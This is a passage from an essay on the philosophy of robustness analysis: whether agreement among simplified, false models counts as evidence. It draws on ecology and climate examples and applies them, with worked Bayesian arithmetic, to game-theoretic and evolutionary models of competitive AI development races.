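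The other three papers are related too. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that they generalise the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, and Trager is an author of both their paper and *Safety Not Guaranteed*. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has a very different structure, with many periods and the option to wait, but its payoffs of 0, −e and −1 are the 1, 1 − e and 0 of *Racing to the Precipice* with one subtracted from each, which doesn't affect incentives.

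That leaves roughly two families of models. They differ in how competitors make decisions, who suffers from a disaster and whether time has value, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement within either. But Han and colleagues cite *Racing to the Precipice*, and in both families competitors pursue a single prize and choose between safety and speed. If those assumptions are wrong, both families share the error. A later section uses probability to consider how much this overlap should lower confidence.

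### Whether the payoffs are right

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the common claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain by breaking a mutual promise to stop. The comparison appears in the title of a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

In the essay's model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, both get 0. If one builds, it loses control of the AI with probability q, which costs both sides D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to get there first. Building while the other side pauses is then worth

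(1 − q) × W − q × D,

which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. An agreement to pause can then hold without punishment if each side is sure the other will pause. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

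This objection holds for most of the race models. Even the safest team in *Racing to the Precipice* and the safest developer in the evolutionary models still build the AI, only more carefully, so these models can't show whether a pause would last. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does let states wait, and if enmity is low enough, they wait until the technology is safe.

A defender of the models can reply that the game in them need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the short race of Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 150 × (1 − p_r). Once p_r is above 0.67, this is less than the 50 it would earn by being safe, and the game is a stag hunt. But imitation still favours unsafe work until p_r reaches 0.78. At p_r = 0.7, a developer in an all-safe population would earn 45 instead of 50 by becoming unsafe. If half the population is already unsafe, however, unsafe developers average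 about 34 and safe ones 25, so unsafe work spreads. A safe agreement is possible in a stag hunt, but developers who only copy successful competitors may never reach it.

The essay's argument about the size of the loss from a disaster is stronger. Suppose a disaster in the same short race made both developers lose nine times the prize, and only the winner's AI could cause one. There would still be a dilemma zone, but it would run from a disaster risk of about 0.02 to 0.11 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. Developers facing a 30 percent chance of disaster would then become safe without regulation.

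The essay's own conclusion also depends on structural assumptions, including that only the winner's AI can cause doom. In a reply to a comment, the author notes that if the loser's AI could cause it too, then over a range of high risks, pausing might be the best choice whatever the other side did. Another commenter argues that winning could be worth as much as doom is bad, or more, which would put the threshold at 50 percent or higher. The essay also gives q the same value however carefully a side builds, so it leaves out the trade-off between safety and speed that the race models study. To test whether a pause would hold under that trade-off, a model would have to let each side choose both whether to build and how carefully.

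## Whether agreement among false models counts as evidence

The race models agree that competitors can take more risk than is good for them as a group, but all of these models are false as descriptions of real companies. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether agreement among false models is a reason to believe what they agree on. The dispute goes back to a remark by the biologist Levins. The philosopher Margherita Harris (2021) notes that people still disagree about what the remark means and whether there is any truth in it.

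### Robust and fragile theorems

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) explains why biologists can't simply build complete models. A faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations or understand the solution. Biologists therefore use simple models with false assumptions, and they often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning the results that such models share despite their different simplifications.

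His example of a robust theorem is that species evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions (a broader niche) when their environment is uncertain. Suppose a wet-loving plant leaves 2 seeds in wet conditions and 0.5 in dry ones, and a dry-loving plant does the reverse. If 60 percent of the ground is wet every year, specialising works better, because wet-loving plants average 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 seeds and an equal mixture of both plants averages 1.25. If instead 60 percent of years are wet, growth multiplies from year to year. Wet-loving plants then grow by a factor of 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 = 1.15 in a typical year, while the mixture does better, growing by a factor of 1.25 if it keeps its proportions.

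Levins's first model works like this example, with two separate environments. His second has a continuous range of environments and assumes that success in one does not help in any other. It gives the same answer, but Levins noticed that both models calculate the best possible population and ignore genetics. He therefore built a third model with one gene that has two variants. The rules of inheritance limit which mixtures can occur, but enough uncertainty still broadens the niche.

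He also gave an example of a fragile theorem, which is that species able to multiply quickly have smaller average populations. Levins writes that this follows from the standard equation for growth with limited resources,

dx/dt = r × x × (K − x) / K,

where x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. Another biologist had derived the same result from a system of many predators and prey with no K in it. So two quite different models agreed, and Levins still rejected the result. In both models a high r speeds up population crashes as well as growth, which nobody intended r to mean. Predation can also reverse the result. If K is 1,000 and predators remove a tenth of the population per unit of time, the population settles at 1,000 × (1 − 0.1/r), which is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

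### The objection from logic

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins seemed to offer a way of supporting claims about nature without observing it. Levins's reply, *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), restates their argument as three cases. Suppose several models all imply a result R. If we know that one of the models is true, R must be true. If we know that all of them are false, their agreement doesn't make R true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove R.

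If every model in a set implies a result and one of the models is true, the result is true, even if we don't know which model that is. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient has one of three infections, all treatable with the same drug, can prescribe it without knowing which infection it is. Builders of toy simulations can't reason this way, because they know that every version is false. False claims can easily imply the same falsehood, as "whales are birds" and "whales are turtles" both imply that whales lay eggs.

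Levins replied that this treats each model as either true or false, when most scientific models are partly true. He divides a model into a core C, which all the versions share, and a part V, which differs between them. If C implies a result R when combined with every admissible V, then C alone implies R, even if no version is true as a whole. If the list of Vs is incomplete, Levins thinks a wide range of them still supports the weaker claim that C usually implies R, which he calls unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology.

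On this reply, robustness is supposed to support the conditional statement that C leads to R, rather than R itself. Establishing R also requires finding out whether C is true. Levins says that observation informs the modeller's choice of the core and of plausible alternatives for the rest, and is used again to test the predictions.

What a robustness analysis finds depends heavily on the list of Vs, as the made-up AI developers show. Let C be their scores, accident chance and copying rule, and let R be the claim that haste spreads. R followed under both of the earlier rules about who loses points in an accident, but it probably fails if an accident scares customers away from all hasty developers for that round. With four hasty developers, there is a 34 percent chance of at least one accident in the first round, and after a round with an accident every new developer copies a careful one. The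 chance of an accident rises as haste spreads, so haste will probably be gone within a few rounds. A modeller who tested only the two earlier rules might conclude that C implies R.

In *Some varieties of robustness* (2006), Woodward warns that several practices share the name "robustness" and that different conditions justify them. When five thermometers agree, we trust the reading because independent instruments are unlikely to make the same error. When a conclusion follows under many different assumptions, what matters is whether someone has tried all the reasonable assumptions, not whether they are independent. According to Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!* (2012), Woodward concludes that a complete list is practically unattainable and that it is unclear how anyone could relax the requirement without losing the justification. He therefore considers this kind of robustness mainly useful for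 revealing assumptions that apparently diverse models share.

The comparison with thermometers also fails for another reason. Thoma (2012), in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, argues that models can't provide varied evidence if they share biases or if modellers selected them for giving the desired result. The Volterra principle is an example of such selection. When Weisberg and Reisman first tried to reproduce it with simulated individual animals, one or both species died out at every setting. They kept the principle and changed the model until both species survived, which required limiting the number of prey. Houkes and Vaesen consider this reasonable, because ecologists already had good evidence for the principle and were using it to judge the model. But then the model's agreement can't also be evidence for the principle.

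### The Volterra principle in four steps

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, tried to answer Orzack and Sober by describing more exactly what modellers do. His main example is the simplest model of predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r when there are no predators, a measures how easily predators catch them, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and predators die at rate m. In this model both populations rise and fall forever. Their averages over a cycle equal the values at which both equations are zero. Setting the first equation to zero gives P = r/a, and setting the second to zero gives V = m/(ab). The ratio of predators to prey is therefore

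P/V = (r/a) × (ab/m) = rb/m.

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio of predators to prey must fall. Suppose r is 0.5 per month, a is 0.01, b is 0.2 and m is 0.4. The averages are then 50 predators and 200 prey, a ratio of 0.25. A pesticide that lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.5 changes the averages to 40 predators and 250 prey, a ratio of 0.16. The prey become more numerous even though the poison kills them, because their average number depends on how fast predators die, not on how fast prey multiply.

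Weisberg first looks for a result that several different models share. He adds density dependence, which means prey multiply more slowly as they approach a maximum number K. This replaces rV with r(1 − V/K)V. He then adds a limit on how many prey one predator can eat. The equilibrium numbers below use the same values as before, with a K of 1,000 and a limit of four prey per predator per month.

| Model | Prey, before and after | Predators, before and after | Predators per prey, before and after |
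|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 200, 250 | 50, 40 | 0.25, 0.16 |
| With density dependence | 200, 250 | 40, 30 | 0.20, 0.12 |
| With density dependence and limited appetite | 277, 392 | 50, 38 | 0.18, 0.10 |

The Volterra principle survives in all three models, but the endless oscillations do not. With density dependence, small swings in the two populations shrink by half about every 14 months. Any amount of density dependence has this effect, however slight. If K is a million, the swings halve only once in about 1,150 years, but they do eventually die out. (An ecologist who watched for a century would hardly notice, so a fragile result can still be a good approximation.)

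The second step is to find the structure that produces the shared result. In this case, the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. In the third step, the modeller interprets this mathematical structure as a claim about animals. The resulting robust theorem is that, other things equal, if two species control each other in this way, a pesticide that harms both will increase the prey and reduce the predators. The fourth step is to look for conditions that break this connection, so that a definite list can replace "other things equal". For example, Räz found that the principle can fail when prey multiply much faster in larger numbers.

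The finished theorem isn't enough to predict what will happen in a particular lake. Someone also has to show that the lake's predators and prey have the structure the theorem describes and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg prefers to establish this by direct investigation but thinks robustness analysis can partly substitute for it. He writes that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the structure, the real phenomenon very likely has it too. This is the weakest step in his account. Modellers can all include a structure just because they learned it from each other, as the overlap between the race papers shows.

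### Low-level confirmation

Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that running more models is not a way of observing nature. In his account, robustness analysis finds the theorem, but low-level confirmation supports it. Low-level confirmation is his term for evidence that a mathematical framework can adequately represent a certain kind of process.

Suppose a biologist has watched a population for 20 generations and found that it follows the standard curve for growth towards a limit. Predicting that it will keep following the curve is risky, because a drought or a disease could interrupt the growth. It is much safer to claim that if the population keeps growing this way, the curve's equation will describe it. People rarely state this claim, but they have reason to believe it because such equations have described real populations before. Similarly, ecologists have reason to think that pairs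 of differential equations can describe predation. So when they show mathematically that one feature of the equations depends on another, they can treat the result as a claim about causes in nature.

Houkes and Vaesen object that low-level confirmation could apply to three things, and that robustness analysis adds little in each case. If it applies to differential equations in general, it is too broad, because people can write false models as differential equations too. If it applies to the predator–prey family of equations, people who use robustness analysis have to assume from the start that the family is suitable, so their results can't make it more credible. If it applies to individual models, we already know which models to trust and don't need their agreement.

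Houkes and Vaesen write, "Robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints". They illustrate the problem with nearly the same equations in another field. Some researchers describe new technologies, such as ballpoint pens replacing fountain pens, as species competing for the same resource. Simulations of these equations showed that when competition is intense, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. The result held over a range of growth rates and strengths of competition. But the simulations didn't include models that explain the spread of technology by imitation among consumers or by old equipment wearing out. The robust result therefore applies only to markets in which competition drives the change, and varying those rates and strengths gives no evidence that real markets are like this.

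If we already have good reason to trust a family of models, and its members differ a lot, a prediction they share can deserve more confidence than a prediction from one of them. But when the family is doubtful, as it is for most simulations of AI risk, agreement among its members adds little.

### Evidence from a model's other results

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova were more sceptical in 2011. According to Lehtinen's *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* (2016), they argued that robustness confirms a result only if modellers can list every possible auxiliary assumption, try them all and be sure that the true one is on the list. Otherwise, modellers have only exchanged one false assumption for another.

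Lehtinen replies that changing a false assumption is meant to show that the result doesn't depend on it, and a replacement that is also false can show this. Each assumption that turns out not to matter is one less possible source of error, even if modellers can never check them all. He agrees, though, that robustness without any observations confirms nothing. He claims instead that it can make existing evidence count towards a result that nobody has tested.

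The evidence gets there through what he calls indirect confirmation. Suppose a theory implies two things, and we can check only one. Continental drift implies that lava on the ocean floor should show stripes of differing magnetic alignment, and also that the climate of a piece of land has changed as it moved. Finding the stripes supports the theory, and through it the claim about climate, even though the stripes are not direct evidence about climate. This is less straightforward with a model, because the checked and unchecked results might depend on different assumptions. If they do, success with the first is no reason to trust the second.

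Lehtinen's main example, which he simplifies heavily, is the prediction that the world will continue to warm. Nobody can check future temperatures yet, but climate models also produce results about the past.

| Climate models | Past warming | Summer sea ice in the Arctic | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2007 international assessment | Correct | Wrong, the ice melted too slowly | Predicted |
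| The quarter of the 2013 models that got the ice right | Correct | Correct | Predicted |

The first row leaves it unclear how much to trust the prediction. The assumption about greenhouse gases may produce both the past and the future warming, while the treatment of sea ice causes the error. Or the prediction may depend on the same faulty components as the error. The second row makes that dependence unlikely, because the newer models replaced the components for sea ice and the atmosphere and still predicted warming. The match with past temperatures is now stronger evidence for the prediction, and the failure with sea ice is weaker evidence against it.

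Robustness can also count against a result. Suppose new models had continued to predict future warming but could no longer reproduce past warming and still got the ice wrong. The prediction would then seem to depend on the assumptions behind the failures, and each extra model that made the prediction would have been evidence against it. Lehtinen suggests that philosophers have disagreed about robustness partly because they have looked at different cases, including ones where it confirms a result, ones where it disconfirms a result and ones where it does neither.

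Climate modellers have also run the corresponding ablation. Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, notes that models with only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes, can't reproduce the rise in temperature between 1860 and 2010. Without this result, a critic could say that every successful model included the greenhouse assumption but none needed it to reproduce the rise.

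The argument is weaker if the models share false assumptions that nobody has varied. Lehtinen accepts that if modellers suspect one of these assumptions of producing the prediction, they should consider the prediction only weakly confirmed. The argument is also weaker if modellers mistake two versions of one assumption for two different assumptions. For example, the race models that measure success per round look different from those that add up income across a network, but both have the same underlying payoffs.

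A further difficulty, raised in Thoma's thesis, is that an assumption can be irrelevant in one model and important in another. For example, the importance of the made-up developers' accident chance depended on who lost points in an accident. Lehtinen answers that modellers who suspect such dependence have to try the combinations of assumptions. This is practical for a toy simulation with four components but not for a climate model with thousands of assumptions.

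In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected that a model's implications are a matter of logic. A perfect reasoner would know them all from the start, so deriving one could not change the reasoner's confidence in anything. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, a forthcoming paper, replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. A modeller may suspect that the Volterra principle depends on prey having nowhere to hide. Deriving it again from a model that includes hiding places removes that suspicion and makes it more likely that the mutual control of predator and prey produces the principle.

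Lehtinen calls this gain non-empirical confirmation because it concerns only which results follow from which assumptions. His rules for it imply that many published checks are worth little. Deriving a result twice from the same assumptions adds nothing, and replacing an assumption that nobody suspected adds almost nothing. The gain is greatest when modellers seriously thought that the result might depend on the assumption they removed. By this standard, the most valuable version of a toy simulation is one that still produces the result when its critics expected it to disappear.

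### Imitation among AI developers

Weisberg would ask whether anyone has shown that the frameworks used in simulations of AI risk can represent AI developers or AI systems. The evolutionary race models assume that developers compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earned more. Biologists have successfully used similar equations for populations in which fitter organisms leave more offspring. But that success gives the race models low-level confirmation only in the broadest and least useful sense, because companies, unlike organisms, don't reproduce.

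A closer comparison is Frank Bass's 1969 model of how new products spread, which divides consumers into innovators and imitators. Houkes and Vaesen report that such models predict sales accurately and that industry has widely adopted them. This is some evidence that imitation equations can describe commercial behaviour. But models based on replacing old equipment or on competition between products produce similar curves, so a good fit doesn't show that imitation is the cause.

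Copying a rival's attitude to safety also differs greatly from buying a product. A product has many potential buyers, who can see what other people have bought. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, whereas the network simulations of Cimpeanu and colleagues contained about a thousand developers. A company can see when a rival releases a model, but often not how much testing the rival skipped or how much it saved by doing so. The imitation rule requires at least a rough knowledge of both.

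The evolutionary race papers don't fit the rule to records of AI companies. Doing so would require data on each company's revenue over time and how long it tested each model before release. If companies imitate success, testing times should fall after a hasty rival does well and rise after a careful one does. If investors are the main influence, testing times should follow funding rounds instead. With so few companies, the data might not show which explanation is right, but we would learn more about the framework from even a rough answer than from another sweep of the selection strength.

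Until then, the imitation framework has low-level confirmation for some related processes but none for AI developers. The models in which teams choose their best response need separate evidence, because a company that calculates its best move can behave differently from one that copies the leader, as in the stag hunt in Han and colleagues' short race.

### Inheritance between AI models

Eicher's simulation makes a different assumption, that AI models pass their beliefs to their successors. Population genetics has plenty of low-level confirmation that genes are separate units that organisms copy with few errors. Whether anything in an AI model is copied this way depends on how developers make the next one. If they fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further), the new model begins as an exact copy, so inheritance is a reasonable description. If they train a new model from scratch,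 it may pick up habits from text that older models wrote, but a particular belief may not arrive intact. The basic version of Eicher's simulation assumes perfect copying in every generation.

Animal breeders test such an assumption by measuring heritability, which they calculate by dividing how far the offspring exceed the average by how far the chosen parents exceed it. Developers could do the same for AI models. Suppose they keep the models that score 0.20 above average on some measure of honesty, and the successors score 0.05 above the old average. Heritability is then 0.25. In Eicher's basic version it is in effect 1, so selection of the same strength would change the real population about a quarter as fast as the simulated one. If heritability measured in one generation repeatedly predicted the change in the next correctly, the inheritance framework would have low-level confirmation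 for that way of making models. Confirmation for fine-tuned models wouldn't automatically extend to models trained from scratch.

Chassang's farms avoid part of this problem because real language models make the decisions, so nobody has to show that an equation can represent how a language model responds to a written constitution. But the replacement of farms and the random rewriting of principles are invented, and the decline in sharing depends on them. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how language models respond to an enforcement rule than about how such rules disappear over time.

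Crawley and Tanaka's framework is the least doubtful of these because it mostly tracks gains and losses, and any population of programs grows when it gains more members than it loses. The earlier proof for rising curves also avoids Woodward's objection, since it covers every such curve and leaves no list of Vs to complete. The core assumption that gains outpace losses as the population grows remains uncertain. The observations behind the model, such as groups of agents that become more capable with size, support parts of the core, and by Lehtinen's reasoning some of this support passes to the predicted population explosion. But the prediction also needs measurements of how gains and losses change with population size. Those are missing, and this support can't replace them.

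Lehtinen's reasoning also helps to decide what to measure in AI races. The conclusion that the race models share depends on the assumption that developers who cut safety work improve their chances of winning. To test this assumption, researchers could measure how much sooner companies release a model when they shorten its testing, and check whether the earlier release wins them customers that they keep. Measuring how a company's safety work changes with its lead over rivals would do little to test the shared conclusion, which doesn't depend on that relationship. It could show which model is better, though, because the models disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

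## How much agreement should raise confidence

Lehtinen explains when agreement among models can add to existing evidence, but not how much it adds. To calculate that, a modeller has to express the question in terms of probability, and must first decide which of two claims the probability is about. The model claim is that the core assumptions produce the result, and the world claim is that the result holds in the real system being modelled. For the race models, the model claim is that competitors who gain from cutting safety take more risk than is good for them as a group, and the world claim is that real AI companies do this.

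### From the model to the world

The world claim also requires that the core assumptions hold in the target and that nothing else there, such as a strict regulator or a fear of lawsuits, overrides their effect. Suppose a modeller is 95 percent sure of the model claim and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that both conditions hold. If these judgements are independent, the probability that the result holds in the world for the reason given in the model is 0.95 × 0.3, or 28.5 percent.

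More modelling could raise this figure only slightly, to 30 percent if the model claim became certain. Evidence about companies that raised the 30 percent to 60 would double the figure to 57 percent.

The result could also hold for another reason. For example, companies might take too much risk because they overestimate their own safety work. If there is a 10 percent chance that some other reason produces the result when the model's explanation fails, the total probability rises to about 36 percent. Treating the judgements as independent is also a simplification, because a core that produces its result only in special circumstances is probably easier to override.

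### Five models that agree

Bayes' rule gives how much new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

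Suppose five models all show a result that a claim predicts. Each model was certain to show it if the claim is true, and had a 0.3 chance of showing it because of some simplification if the claim is false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five would show the result when the claim is false is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, so their agreement favours the claim by 1/0.00243, or about 411 to 1. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) traces this argument to the philosopher William Wimsatt, who pointed out in 1981 that each additional independent method makes a joint failure less likely.

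Now suppose that, if the claim is false, a shared error also has a 0.2 chance of making all five models agree. The probability of five false results becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.00243, or about 0.202, and the agreement favours the claim only about 5 to 1. The table shows both cases for a claim that starts with a probability of 0.2.

| Agreeing models | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | New probability | Likelihood ratio, possible shared error | New probability |
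|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 45% | 2.3 | 36% |
| 2 | 11 | 74% | 3.7 | 48% |
| 3 | 37 | 90% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 411 | 99% | 4.95 | 55% |
| 10 | about 169,000 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 56% |

If the models might share an error, the probability that the claim is true barely changes after the third model agrees. The shared error alone produces agreement a fifth of the time when the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5, and the probability can't exceed 55.6 percent however many models agree.

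The same arithmetic shows roughly how much overlap matters among the race models. If the six models had independent errors at this rate, their agreement would favour their shared conclusion 1,372 to 1. If they count as only two models, one for each family, the ratio is 11 to 1. Allowing a 20 percent chance that both families share an error, such as the assumption that competitors pursue a single prize, lowers it to 3.7 to 1. If the conclusion starts with a probability of 20 percent, these ratios raise it to 99.7, 74 and 48 percent respectively. Counting each family as one model slightly understates the evidence, because the later papers in a family do test some changes. The error rates are invented, and there is no record of past successes and failures of AI risk models from which to estimate them.

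Agreement also supports the world claim much less than the model claim. Suppose the model claim starts at 50 percent and the extra conditions again have a 30 percent chance of holding. If we ignore other routes to the result, the world claim starts at 15 percent. If agreement then raises the model claim to 95 percent, the odds of that claim increase by a factor of 19. The world claim rises to 28.5 percent, and its odds increase by a factor of only about 2.3. If the core doesn't match the target, every model in the set shares that error about the world.

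### The trouble with independence

One defence of robustness treats agreement among models as varied evidence. Bayesians often argue that varied evidence supports a claim more than repeated evidence does, because different sources are less likely to agree if the claim is false. In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness*, Justus (2012) criticises the use of this argument to show that robustness is itself confirmation, focusing on complex models of ecosystems and the climate. The argument works only if the models would be unlikely to agree when the claim is false. We can estimate how likely thermometers are to agree on a wrong reading by testing them against known temperatures, but models with a common core may agree because of that core, whatever the world is like.

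Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, defend a Bayesian argument for very simple models. Their example comes from finance, where large price changes tend to follow other large ones. One model treats traders like particles in a fluid that is changing phase, and another treats trading strategies as a population under natural selection. Both models include traders who differ from one another, and both reproduce several such patterns. Casini and Landes argue that the models together can support the hypothesis that these differences are necessary for the patterns. They prove only that such support is possible under certain assumptions, and do not calculate its size. They also show that when the auxiliary assumptions are not independent, repeating a model can support a hypothesis more than varying it. Their example also has an advantage over most simulations of AI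 risk, because economists have already observed the patterns that the models reproduce.

Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong requirement, because good robustness analyses fail each of the several versions he considers. The results of two models are not independent if the models share a core, as Orzack and Sober had noted, because getting the result from one makes it more likely in the other. The models' errors usually aren't independent either. Two predator–prey models that differ only in whether prey can hide share nearly all their other simplifications, so a modeller who learns that one is misleading should become more suspicious of the other. A third version requires each result to add the same support whether or not we know the others, but a scientist who has seen the same thing in several kinds of pollen learns less from trying another kind.

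Stegenga and Menon explain that requiring independence is meant to ensure that agreement comes from the thing under study and not from an error-prone feature the methods share. Schupbach instead proposes identifying such a feature and testing whether it explains the agreement.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach's main example is the jiggling of small particles in liquid, now called Brownian motion. The botanist Robert Brown noticed it in 1827 in pollen from one plant, *Clarkia pulchella*, and first thought that the unusual size and shape of the grains might cause it. He then saw it in pollen from other plants, which ruled out that explanation. Seeing it in powdered minerals ruled out a life force as the cause. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that the motion came from movements within the fluid,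 in line with Albert Einstein's molecular explanation of 1905. Many of these experiments were nearly identical, but each was useful if it differed in a way that tested a remaining explanation.

For a new model to help in this way, five conditions have to hold:

- Earlier models have produced the result.
- Both the favoured explanation and a rival would explain those earlier results.
- The two explanations compete, either because they can't both be true or because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.
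- The favoured explanation strongly predicts that the new model will show the result, and the rival strongly predicts that it won't.
- The new model shows the result.

Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e by

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)],

where P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a strong explanation scores close to 1.

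The gain in confidence from eliminating a rival explanation depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results. In the simplest case, only one explanation can be true, the rival rules out the new result, and all the others predict it with certainty. The new probability of the favoured explanation is then its old probability divided by (1 − the rival's old probability). If the favoured explanation and the rival each start at 40 percent, the favoured one rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent. If they start at 78 and 2 percent, it rises only to 0.78/0.98, or just under 80 percent. In this case, a new model adds nothing if it keeps the feature that would explain the earlier results if the rival were true, however much it differs otherwise.

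Suppose the possible shared error in the five-model example comes from one suspect assumption. Adding a sixth model that keeps the assumption raises the probability only from 55.3 to 55.5 percent. If the sixth model drops the assumption but still shows the result, the probability rises to 80 percent, provided the new model's own chance of a false result is 0.3. The chance of six false results is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3⁶, or about 0.061.

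Lehtinen objects to the requirement that the favoured explanation make the new result nearly certain. He thinks this is plausible only when the change to the model is so small that modellers already expect it not to matter, whereas a useful test involves real doubt. A result can still raise confidence when the favoured explanation leaves some doubt about it, but by less. Suppose the favoured explanation and its rival each start at 40 percent, with 20 percent for other explanations. If the new result has a 10 percent chance under the rival and an 80 percent chance under the favoured and other explanations, it raises the probability of the favoured explanation to 62 percent. If the favoured explanation made the result certain and the other chances stayed the same, the probability would rise to 67 percent.

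### Climate models

Eric Winsberg has applied this approach to climate science. In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, he holds that lines of evidence jointly strengthen a conclusion when each one rules out a plausible alternative explanation. In *Robustness* (Winsberg 2018), a chapter of his book *Philosophy and Climate Science*, he recommends Schupbach's account for both models and experiments.

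Winsberg's example is a simulation in which doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere eventually warms the planet by more than 2 °C. One explanation is that the real climate would warm this much. Another is that the simulation divides the planet into grid cells that are too large. If the result remains after a modeller halves the cell size, and then halves it again, the second explanation becomes much less likely. The result could still come from how the simulation represents clouds, which are too small for the grid, so the modeller next tries a different representation.

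In a review of *Philosophy and Climate Science*, Lusk reports that Winsberg considers the models in most real sets of climate models too similar to one another to rule out the relevant rivals for most hypotheses. Winsberg finds stronger support for a minimum level of warming, where model results agree with other evidence. Ryan O'Loughlin adds that climate models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say which rival their agreement eliminates. Toy simulations have an advantage here because a modeller can usually change one suspect assumption, leave everything else alone and rerun the program the same day.

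### The objection from model land

Margherita Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it carries over to many models. The movement of molecules can explain why pollen jiggles, because both are in the world. But the results of a simulation occur only in what Harris calls "model land". Even if AI companies do take too much risk, that fact alone can't explain why a program shows them doing so. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for answering the question, and not just by luck, in the same way that a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works.

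Harris then argues that this fuller explanation doesn't fit Schupbach's conditions when models make incompatible assumptions, such as two different representations of clouds. If a modeller thinks that at most one representation can be adequate except by luck, the explanation that both are adequate has a probability of zero. If the modeller thinks that the difference between them doesn't matter, both models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they won't. Harris holds that not knowing which of these is true doesn't help, since Schupbach's account fails either way.

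This last step is doubtful. Suppose a modeller thinks there is an even chance that the choice of cloud representation matters. If it doesn't, the second model is certain to agree with the first, and if it does, the second has a 50 percent chance of agreeing. Agreement then raises the probability that the choice doesn't matter from 50 to 67 percent. The modeller has learned something only about the models, though. Harris's objection concerns inferences to the world claim, where it has more force because ruling out one assumption as the source of a result doesn't show that the models are adequate in other respects.

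Harris also describes a case in which agreement is good evidence even though nothing explains it. An investigator questions people in a room, knowing that exactly one of them witnessed a murder. Suppose there are ten people and five equally likely suspects, and everyone except the witness guesses at random. If the first person names suspect 1, the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 20 to 28 percent. It reaches 60 percent if the first five people all name suspect 1, and 100 percent if all ten do. The investigator doesn't need to explain why they agree, because each additional answer makes it more likely that the witness has already spoken.

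A set of models might support the world claim in the same way if at least one of them is adequate, but modellers of AI risk don't know whether one is. If there is only an even chance that the room contains a witness, ten matching answers bring the probability to 60 percent, not to certainty. Harris warns that defending robustness this way requires knowing what an adequate model could look like and how well the chosen models cover the possibilities.

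### Two rivals in an AI race

Han and colleagues' simulation of a short AI race illustrates how to look for a rival explanation. At a disaster risk of 50 percent, the race is in the dilemma zone, where developers become unsafe even though they would be better off collectively if they were safe. The favoured explanation is that developers gain from haste, since against a safe rival an unsafe developer averages a payoff of 75 per round, while a safe one averages 50.

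The result might instead come from the copying rule. A modeller can test this by replacing the rule and keeping the payoffs. In the new version, all the developers start out safe, then take turns calculating which strategy would earn more against the current population and adopting it.

The first developer to choose would earn 75 from unsafe work and 50 from safe work, so it becomes unsafe. Later developers face a growing share of unsafe competitors, against whom unsafe work earns 37.5 and safe work earns nothing, so they become unsafe too. When the risk is 50 percent, the result therefore holds without copying, which rules out the rival explanation that it depends on copying. Moving the developers to a square grid, as Cimpeanu and colleagues did, would not have ruled this out, because developers on the grid still copy each other.

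At a 70 percent risk, however, the race is the stag hunt described earlier, so developers who start out safe and calculate their best strategy stay safe, while copying still favours unsafe work. The result depends on how developers change their behaviour, so a modeller shouldn't report it as a consequence of the payoffs alone.

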